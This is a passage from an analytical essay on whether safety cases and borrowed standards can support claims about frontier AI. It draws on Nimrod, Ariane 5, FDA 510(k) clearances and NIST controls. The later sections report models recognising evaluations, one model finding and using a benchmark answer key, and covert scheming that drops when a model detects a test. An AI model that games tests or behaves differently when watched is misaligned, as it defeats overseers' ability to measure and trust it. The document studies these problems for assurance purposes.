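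The safety researcher Peter Ladkin thinks less of the psychology applies here than people suppose. Writing on the System Safety mailing list in 2014, he described confirmation bias in its original sense as a loop in which someone believes a thing, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more. An engineer told to argue for safety may be behaving more like a barrister, and may not believe the conclusion.

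Believers and advocates need different remedies. Someone else has to look for the weak points a believer can't see, while an advocate may know exactly where they are and need a reason to disclose them. The Nimrod project had both problems. The ministry's team took the aircraft's safety for granted, and BAE knew about the open hazards but didn't disclose how many there were.

The usual reply to Leveson is that reviewers check safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously because of confirmation bias, and that Leveson pays them too little attention. He used to be one of those regulators and helped develop the British regime. But the Nimrod's safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little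 effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the group saw it as a formality. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

A stronger safeguard is to have a second team write the case that the system is unsafe, and to give the decision-maker both cases. At least somebody then has the job of looking for H73. Whether reviewers can tell strong support from weak is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.

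### Checking what is easy to check

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything a hospital or company does, so they check its own system for controlling its work. The organisation then arranges its work to leave records that auditors can check. Eventually an audit can go smoothly and reveal little about the work itself. Kroll and colleagues use Power's phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" to describe what documentation of AI systems can become.

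Power wrote about auditing in general, but safety inquiries have found much the same thing. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave quoted this evidence and found the same fault in audits of military safety cases, which looked at process more than substance. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who confirms only that the right committee discussed a test result is likewise checking process rather than substance.

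Supporters of safety cases answer that an explicit argument exposes gaps that a checklist hides. An auditor could have ticked the checklist item "hazard analysis carried out", because BAE had carried one out. An argument for the same aircraft would need the claim "we have controlled every serious hazard", which is false as long as H73 is open.

This is a good answer, but it assumes that somebody looks at the list of hazards. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method behind Goal Structuring Notation, warned about diagrams that claim every hazard has been dealt with acceptably but cite a log that is less clear on the point. A busy reviewer can accept that claim without reading the log, just as they can accept a tick on a checklist.

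Explicit arguments may help most where a rule leaves people a choice, as a contributor to the System Safety mailing list suggested in summing up a debate with Leveson. For example, NIST's controls leave blanks for the developer to fill in, such as how often to review access. An auditor who checks only whether the developer keeps to its own schedule will find nothing wrong with reviews every five years. If the developer also had to justify that interval in writing, it would have trouble doing so.

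### When the visible structure becomes the rule

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do, so they set up visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. As these became common, judges increasingly treated them as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they worked, so employers in effect helped define what it meant to obey the law.

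This is worse than Power's problem in one respect. An auditor who has been checking the wrong thing can decide to look harder, but that may make no legal difference once courts accept the structure as compliance.

Edelman's work suggests a danger in California's SB 53, whose defenders hope that lawmakers will learn from the safety frameworks developers design themselves. If most developers publish thin frameworks, lawmakers and courts looking for a norm will find that thin frameworks are common practice. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which relies on published audits, raises a similar worry. These problems can arise without anyone faking records, which accusers say the compliance start-up Delve did.

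Defenders of documents have less to say here, but they can point out that Edelman's evidence comes from employment law, where courts mostly see disputes after the harm, whereas a safety regulator can inspect a system beforehand. A regulator with evidence that a system breaks the law can also challenge the EU's presumption of conformity. And a published commitment gives outsiders something definite to enforce.

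Each of these replies depends on a regulator with the staff and the will to question what companies submit. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that transparency is effective only when the information goes to institutions that can act on it.

### Paperwork that crowds out the work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what people do in the name of safety from whether the job is safe. Filling in a risk assessment is safety work, and it may make the job safer, more dangerous or neither. Organisations have reason to keep doing it regardless, because it shows managers, customers and regulators that they take safety seriously. This can leave staff less time to deal with the hazard itself.

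Leveson calls the extreme form a "Paperwork Culture". In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes employees who spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Her example is again the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave similarly wrote of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

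It's harder to show that the paperwork displaced better work. The Review also blames years of cuts and reorganisation, including a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of the chapter on this period, records that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". If the ministry had cancelled the safety case, the £400,000 might have gone towards the savings target instead of duct inspections. The paperwork probably did more harm by creating false confidence. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

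The reply to Rae and Provan is that writing a safety case can itself be work on the hazard. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of the British regime, which reported that some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software did the writing. A developer that had an AI model draft its safety case would save a lot of time but could lose the main benefit.

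So it matters a great deal who writes the safety case, and when. One witness told Lord Cullen's inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and several executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a team which sees the task as producing a document tends to write it too late to influence the design. A practical test would be to ask the writers what they changed in the system because of something they noticed while writing. If they changed nothing, Rae and Provan's criticism probably applies.

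### A written assumption about a test environment

AI developers have their own example of a false statement that went unnoticed. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents that had occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of its Claude models. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

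In Goal Structuring Notation, "the test environment has no internet access" would go in an assumption box, with no evidence attached. If anyone checked this assumption against the actual network, the check missed that it was false. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. An engineer could have tested the assumption in seconds before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

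Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company began reviewing its past tests in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, rather than finding the problem through a routine audit. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found no other case of similar or worse severity.

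Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents partly a failure of operational security and says the company has developed new practices for outside evaluators.

The case supports the critics, because the written description was wrong and only inspection revealed this. But the transcripts Anthropic inspected were also documents. Software recorded them while the models were running, which gives a reader good reason to trust them more than a description of the environment that somebody wrote in advance. Good logs also let Anthropic go back months later and look for a fault that nobody had thought of at the time.

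### Was the Nimrod just a bad safety case?

Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a seriously flawed example. Haddon-Cave's findings give this complaint some support. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to discourage writers from assuming safety. They were to be short and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The armed forces kept using safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

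However, as a contributor to the System Safety mailing list put it, the defence that something was "not proper use" of safety cases becomes less convincing each time somebody does the same thing and calls the result a safety case. Haddon-Cave acknowledged that many of his criticisms weren't new, since Lord Cullen had heard similar ones about the railways years earlier. A method that works only when applied carefully may still be a poor choice for an industry that is moving quickly. Nobody seems to have counted how often ordinary organisations produce safety cases like Nimrod's, which one would need to know to judge whether it is.

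### What would replace the documents?

As an alternative to safety cases, Leveson points to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which sets strict requirements for keeping submarine hulls watertight. The Navy has lost one submarine since the programme began, the USS *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from a planned overhaul. SUBSAFE still requires engineers to keep verifiable records of what they measured and tested. But those records concern particular welds and valves, and the engineers don't have to write an argument that the whole submarine is safe.

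Wilkinson doubts that the prescriptive rules used for submarines would work elsewhere. A single organisation runs only a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms of very different designs. He adds that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproven claim that anyone who follows them will be safe. Few companies develop frontier AI, which helps the case for such rules, but their models change every few months and customers use them for almost anything.

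Kroll and colleagues would keep the documents but change what depends on them. They consider documentation necessary but not sufficient for a working safety process, and they say its usual justification, that it improves communication about risk, still needs testing. A large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none.

Their example of a record with consequences is the error budget, which large internet companies use to keep services running. Suppose managers agree that a service must be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure over 30 days. If engineers use up the 43 minutes, they stop launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often override the rule, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The rule works because managers agree on the consequences before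 they know how long the service will be down. An AI developer could treat open hazards the same way, by agreeing in advance not to release a model while any hazard like H73 remains unassessed.

### How little either side can prove

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson could find no source for this and says that published North Sea data don't support it. He does agree with her that rigorous studies are scarce. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but call the evidence for their value poor. The main study they found, which NASA published in 2017, relies on interviews and earlier literature. Habli and colleagues take the danger of confirmation bias seriously but reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

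Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. If 200 oil platforms each had a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year, we would expect one accident among them over five years, with a 37% chance of none. If safety cases halved the risk, the chance of none would rise to 61%. So five years without an accident would be only weak evidence that safety cases work, and a single accident would be no stronger evidence that they don't.

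Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with specific alternatives and to study the steps by which each is meant to prevent harm. In their example, makers of aircraft software could write a safety case, keep a detailed log of hazards or produce the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how software failures could endanger the aircraft, and then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar software that controls wheel brakes, but could reduce accidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Frontier AI looks more like the taxiing software, because both the technology and its dangers are unfamiliar.

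They expect such a comparison to be expensive and think it is more practical to observe real projects closely. A researcher could sit with the team that writes an AI developer's safety case and note each time an objection leads someone to change the model, its safeguards or the release date.

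## When a standard or a test result can be carried over to a different system

A new kind of system has few standards or test results, so people who make safety claims about it borrow them from older systems. A company might protect a language model with controls that NIST wrote for ordinary computers, or cite tests of last year's model as evidence about this year's. Both are analogical extensions, in which someone applies a standard or result from one system to another because the two seem alike. This can produce an overclaim even when the source is good and quoted accurately, since the similarity may have nothing to do with why the first system was safe.

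### When an analogy supports its conclusion

In an argument by analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, two systems are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature. From this we conclude that the second has that feature too, or something like it. Here the first system might be an old model, the second a new one, and the further feature being too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

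The form of an analogy doesn't by itself support the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody should infer from this that congruent line segments are too. Adding more similarities of this kind wouldn't help. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for inferences from analogy.

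In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions for a good analogy. The known similarities must be causally connected, in the first system, to the feature that the argument carries over to the second. The second system must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Hesse also required the two systems to share observable properties, but according to the encyclopedia this is too narrow because many good analogies in physics rest on shared mathematics.

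Courts reason in a similar way when they extend a precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. She had had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a faulty crane could not rely on the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the outcome depended on whether the injured person could have checked for defects.

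Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" that points attracted in his laboratory. He had no causal theory to connect them. A strong statistical link can sometimes substitute for a known cause. The philosopher John Norton would drop general conditions altogether. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains that Norton thinks each analogy gets its force from a local fact about the systems involved. For someone tracing a safety claim, Hesse and Norton both give reason to ask what fact connects the similarity to the conclusion. That fact is the warrant, and if nobody can name it, the extension has no visible support.

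### Every test relies on a likeness

Engineers test jet engines by firing dead birds into them. In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), the sociologist John Downer studied engineers' disagreements over how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and how to fire them. A result is evidence of how an engine would handle a real flock only if the test resembles a real collision in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Engineers can check that judgement with another test, but they then have to judge that test too.

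Even a result from the right model is, to some extent, carried over from a different system. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, describes a deployed agent as six components: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users. Changing any of them may change what the agent does. On this view, a developer who tests a model without a browser and then sells it with one has tested a different system.

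Some evidence carries over to a changed system better than other evidence. Huang analysed 456 recorded runs of customer service agents for a telephone company. In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, and the benchmark scored this as a success. Counting such failures supports a conclusion only about those runs. A gate, software that checks each proposed action and refuses forbidden ones, can rule out the failure in every run of the system it guards, provided that every relevant action passes through it and its information is current.

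Hesse's causal condition explains the difference. If the company replaces the model, the gate's guarantee should carry over because the gate made it true, but the failure count should not because it depended on the old model. Gates can't replace tests, though, because they can stop an agent from restoring a line but can't make it run a diagnostic after each repair.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. One function aligned the instruments before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running briefly afterwards so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that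 had worked well.

The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number exceeded that limit, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier.

Ariane 4's engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up slowly. Ariane 5 used the same software, but its horizontal velocity built up faster, so the reasoning no longer applied.

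The engineers could have checked this on the ground. The specification for the guidance unit left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and the tests of the whole system simulated the unit instead of using the real one, partly because its record on Ariane 4 led people to consider it already qualified. Feeding the new trajectory into the real unit would have exposed the fault and shown that the Ariane 4 record didn't apply to Ariane 5.

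### Medical devices that are "substantially equivalent"

American law routinely allows this kind of extension for medical devices. Most devices that need review before sale in the United States go through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

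This rule is reasonable for a single step, and close to Hesse's condition that the second system must lack nothing essential. But a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, and small differences add up. Suppose reviewers ignored drops of up to two percentage points in the share of tumours a scanner detects. After five generations, a scanner's detection rate could be ten points below the original's, even though every device passed review.

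Many of the first predicates in these chains were on sale before 1976, when the law began to require review. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, pointed out in 2011 that nobody had systematically assessed those devices for safety and effectiveness. A complete trace through 510(k) clearances can therefore end at a product that no regulator ever examined.

In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. For example, a chain might start with software that measures a lump a doctor has already found and lead to software that looks for lumps by itself. Unlike the first program, the second can fail to detect a tumour.

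The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, but a hospital may never learn that a program missed a tumour, so such a fault may not lead to a recall. A later study by Lee and colleagues, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. Recalls were more common when the maker had reported no clinical validation. This is only an association, and it doesn't separate devices that closely resembled their predicates from those that didn't, but it fits the view that equivalence is a poor substitute for testing the new device on patients.

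### Old controls and new threats

Control catalogues raise the same problem when people apply them to AI. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists 17 threats to language models and assigns controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to each one. Readers can check these assignments against the catalogue's text.

Bias amplification, for example, occurs when a model makes a social bias in its training data worse. Maloyan measures it by dividing the bias in the model's outputs by the bias in the data, so a result above 1 means amplification. The thesis assigns three controls to it: PM-9, PL-8 and SI-19. NIST wrote SI-19, "De-identification", to protect privacy. It requires an organisation to remove chosen personal details from its datasets and check that the removal works, and its text doesn't mention bias.

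Suppose a bank's staff approved loans for 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, a gap of 10 points. A model trained on these decisions approves 62% and 42%, a gap of 20 points, so the ratio of the model's gap to the staff's is 2. The bank then follows SI-19 and removes names and social security numbers. If the model didn't use those details, its decisions and the ratio stay the same. If the bank also removes the record of each applicant's group, it can no longer calculate the ratio.

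The assignment has some merit. Maloyan argues that weakening a model's association with sensitive attributes both reduces bias and protects privacy, and removing those attributes from the data might help weaken that association. But Maloyan also warns that differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can identify individuals, can amplify bias by reducing accuracy most for small groups. NIST lists differential privacy as an enhancement under SI-19, so a bank that applied this control thoroughly could make its bias problem worse.

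The other two controls do not specifically address bias either. PL-8 requires a description of how the system's design protects information and privacy, and PM-9 requires an organisation-wide strategy for managing risk. A bank could include bias among the risks in its strategy, but PM-9 does not require it to.

Other rows in Maloyan's table vary in quality.

| Threat | Assigned control | What the control requires | Does the reason for it carry over? |
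|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of a model's output | SI-10 | Check that inputs are valid | Yes. The model's output is another program's input |
| Unsafe handling of a model's output | SI-11 | Keep exploitable details out of error messages | Hardly |
| Poisoned training data | SI-7 | Detect unauthorised changes to software and information | Only for changes made after someone approved the data |
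| Jailbreaking | SI-7 | The same | No. A jailbreak changes no files |
| Model theft | SC-28 | Protect stored information | For stolen files, but not for copying through queries |

SI-10 carries over well. If a chatbot writes a database command and another program runs it, the damage happens in the same way as when a human attacker types the command. NIST's discussion of SI-10 describes that mechanism, in which a program mistakes data for instructions. The table omits SI-15, which looks more relevant than SI-11. SI-15 requires an organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content.

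SI-7 typically works by comparing digital fingerprints of files. This would not detect a jailbreak, because the attacker only sends the model text and its files don't change. "Model theft" can mean stealing the stored model, but Maloyan defines it as recreating a model by sending it many queries, without access to its internal numbers. Encrypting the stored model would protect against the first kind of theft but not the second.

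Maloyan labels the assignments as examples, says that the choice of controls must rest on a risk assessment, and uses the table as background to experiments on other subjects. The table is useful as a list of places to look, but citing it as support is risky. If a company wrote, "We address bias amplification with SI-19, in line with published mappings," a reader who checked only the thesis would find the mapping and miss that the catalogue's own description of SI-19 doesn't support the claim.

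### Adapting the controls instead

NIST is trying a more careful kind of extension called an overlay, which selects catalogue controls for a particular kind of system and adds guidance for the people who implement them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how an overlay can also modify controls to address unique risks and fill in the blanks that the catalogue leaves open.

An overlay entry for SI-7 might fill the first blank with "model weights, system prompts and approved training data". It could add that the control detects tampering with these files but not jailbreaks, so the developer needs something else for those. The entry would then state why the control carries over and where that reason stops applying, neither of which Maloyan's table has a place to record.

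NIST proposes overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they are unlikely to cover unfair loan decisions.

Nobody can conform to NIST's control overlays for AI yet. As of its last update, on 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI from January 2026, but no initial public draft of any overlay. That update changed the project's name from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems", to follow the order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in September. The earlier documents keep their old titles, so a reader tracing a claim about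 these overlays may have to search under both names.

NIST also changes the catalogue. In August 2025 it issued a minor release that added some controls and enhancements and revised one enhancement of SI-7. A claim that extends a control to AI should therefore name the catalogue release as well as the control.

### Functional safety and trained software

Functional safety standards cover electronics and software whose failure could hurt people. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. The strictest level of IEC 61508 requires equipment that runs continuously to have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine.

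The standards therefore rely heavily on engineers specifying what the software must do, reviewing the code, and testing every branch of it. The justification is that faults in ordinary software come from mistakes in the specification or the code, and that these practices find most of them.

This connection does not hold for a trained neural network. Its code is short and runs in much the same way for every input, while its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. Testing a pedestrian detector on one photograph of a street can exercise every line of its code, yet reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next photograph. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who analysed ISO 26262 for machine learning in 2017, also pointed out that the standard expects a specification, whereas engineers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising pedestrians because nobody can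 completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

Much of the rest carries over. Engineers can still list hazards and surround the network with ordinary software that keeps the car below a set speed. Standards bodies have started to specify where existing standards apply. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards can cover the first, can cover the second with additional measures, and can't cover the third. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. Readers now have reason to ask which parts of a driving system are covered by a claim that it "follows ISO 26262".

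### Borrowed words

In the 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticised AI developers for borrowing terms such as "safety" and "risk" from older industries and changing their meaning. She objected in particular to equating safety with alignment. A system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people if the designers overlooked a hazard.

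Khlaaf also argued that risk has no clear meaning until someone says where and how a system will operate. She proposed borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which states the roads, speeds and weather a car is built for. The developer of a language model would similarly have to state the model's intended uses before claiming that it is safe.

This is a strong objection to claims that don't specify a use, such as "our safest model yet", but a weaker one to claims about dangerous abilities. A model that can break into hardened networks is worrying whether it is used in a tax office or a school. The York engineers concede the same about behaviours such as undermining human oversight. But Khlaaf's point about words applies to claims about dangerous abilities too. "Safety case" brings to mind a nuclear power station with decades of inspections behind it, so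 a reader may credit a developer with rigour because of the phrase alone.

### From an earlier model to a new one

AI developers release new versions too often to repeat every test each time. Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can skip the independent outside evaluation otherwise expected for a particular risk, such as help with cyber attacks, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model is normally one that has been through the full assessment. To use this exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for negligible differences. The developer must also know of no other difference, for instance in the model's abilities or safeguards, that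 would be likely to raise the risk.

The code avoids some of the problems seen in cases like 510(k). It applies to each risk separately, and long chains of comparisons can't form if the reference models have themselves had a full assessment. But a developer that "knows of no other difference" may treat two models as similar only because it hasn't found the difference. The benchmark condition is also weak when both models get nearly everything right, because equal scores then no longer show equal ability. On AISI's hardest simulated network, for instance, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate, although the newer model broke in for less than half the cost. A developer would need a measure on which the models aren't already close to the maximum.

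Developers have used similar rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported that the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, as defined in its safety policy, and so did not require a full new assessment. The policy's criteria were the increase in effective computing power and the amount of further training since the last assessment. These criteria are sensible because both factors contribute to a model's abilities. Anthropic still reran many of its automated tests, which gave readers some direct evidence in addition to the comparison.

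### Models that recognise a test

Any test result has to be carried over to real use, and some AI models can tell a test from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence. Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from one set of programming tasks and 16% of a test for destructive coding. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out which web research benchmark it was probably being tested on, found the answer key and used it.

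OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, found evidence that at least some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. They had also trained models not to scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals. Covert behaviour fell after the training, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

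Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use:

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test appears to confirm it. The −20 is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a figure for a released model.

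Running more tests of the same kind won't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. One model might behave well in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If a benchmark draws equally on the two kinds of setting and reports only the average, both models score 50%. Telling them apart requires comparing their results in each setting.

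How much this weakens a claim depends on the claim's form. A claim that a model can do something still holds if the model was seen doing it, at least for the conditions of the test. A claim that the model does it 5% of the time becomes less certain. The most vulnerable claim is that some bad behaviour stays below a threshold, particularly if a model could suppress that behaviour when it recognises a test. Evidence of danger therefore carries over better than evidence of safety. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, unless it found the answers somewhere, but a model that fails may not have tried.

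The proposed remedy is an audit called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, builds a second version of the test that looks like ordinary use, and runs the same model on both. If the results differ, the auditor removes possible clues that it is a test one at a time to see which ones matter, then rewrites the claim to fit the remaining evidence. Under TRACE, OpenAI and Apollo can say that covert behaviour decreased in their test conditions after the training against scheming, but not that it decreased in ordinary use.

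Vishwarupe and colleagues used only published reports and made no new measurements, so it is unclear how well the audit works in practice. The hardest step is creating a second version of the test that resembles ordinary use in the ways that affect the model's behavior. They suggest asking people to guess which version is which, but admit that a model may detect differences people miss. This is Downer's problem of judging whether a test is similar enough to real use, except that here the model being tested can also judge the similarity. Some tests have no counterpart in ordinary use, and for these they say the question must stay open.

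### The case for borrowing

Extending an existing standard to a new system is sometimes reasonable, because at first the alternative is usually no standard at all. Europe's standards for high-risk AI are years late, and NIST's overlays are still outlines. NIST gives two reasons for starting from its existing catalogue of controls: the security of an AI system is closely tied to the security of the computers it runs on, and many organisations already know how to implement and assess the controls. For example, a model's weights are files that a thief can copy like any others, so a developer would be foolish to wait for AI-specific rules before limiting access to them.

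Extending a result to a different system also suggests what to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for drugs against muscle spasms when one compound, later sold as Demerol, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then, only morphine had done that, so he guessed that the compound might also relieve pain. Researchers tested it on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people, and it did. Franklin likewise wrote "Let the experiment be made" after listing his dozen similarities.

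The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article notes that "plausible" can mean either that an idea deserves investigation or that it has some degree of probability. Many analogies establish only that an idea deserves investigation. A new model's similarity to an old, safe one is a good reason to expect a certain test result, and sometimes to run a smaller test. A developer that publishes the expected result as evidence has moved from claiming that the idea deserves investigation to claiming that it has some degree of probability.

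### What a justified extension states

Hesse's conditions, Huang's list of components and the reports that TRACE requires overlap a good deal. Together they suggest that someone who extends a standard or result should state:

1. The source, with its version. For a test, this includes the model, prompt, tools and permissions.
2. The reason the result held, or the harm the requirement prevents, in the original system.
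3. The evidence that the same reason applies to the new system.
4. The known differences, and the possible ones that nobody has checked.
5. The claim that remains, worded no more widely than the reason allows.
6. The changes that would make the extension out of date.

Ariane 5's engineers could have filled in the second line with "The number stays small because horizontal velocity builds up slowly." They would then have found the third line hard to complete.

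In the invented cyber claim, suppose the company wants to reuse the 20 failed attempts as evidence about a new version of its model. It might write that the old model failed because it couldn't find unknown flaws in software, that the new version has had further training only on customer service, and that nobody has checked whether this training affected its programming ability. The obvious test is to give the new version the flaw-finding tasks that the old model came closest to solving, because an improvement should show up there first.

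Extending a test result to real use calls for a larger experiment. The developer that saw scheming in 5% of test runs and claimed a limit of 10% would need about 430 independent runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10% in realistic conditions. If the runs aren't independent, it would need more. The developer should also set the 10% limit before looking at the results.

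Borrowed controls often take less work to test, because an assessor can create the threat and observe the result. To test SI-7 against jailbreaks, the assessor jailbreaks a copy of the model with the control switched on and checks for an alert, which SI-7 will not raise. To test SI-19 against bias, the bank removes the personal details, retrains its model and recalculates the ratio.

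## Whether published claims about frontier models lead back to evidence

Readers need to know what a test was to judge its result, or a developer's reasons for applying that result to a new model, but developers often publish too little about their tests. Chaudhury could directly verify only about a fifth of the claims in the audit. Other researchers have read fewer documents more closely to find where claims can no longer be traced to their evidence.

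In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities. He concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. The models often did well on tests of biological and cyber ability, and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores were still reassuring. He also thought the tests drew out too little of the models' ability, and that the companies published too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests had missed.

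Developers now concede some thresholds that they used to argue their models were below, as OpenAI did with its Critical rating for cybersecurity. But they still claim that other models fall below a threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, does not.

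### How a test result becomes a label

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) covers eight release documents: OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, two Google DeepMind documents on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's report on Muse Spark. For each one, Samadi asked whether an outside reader could trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

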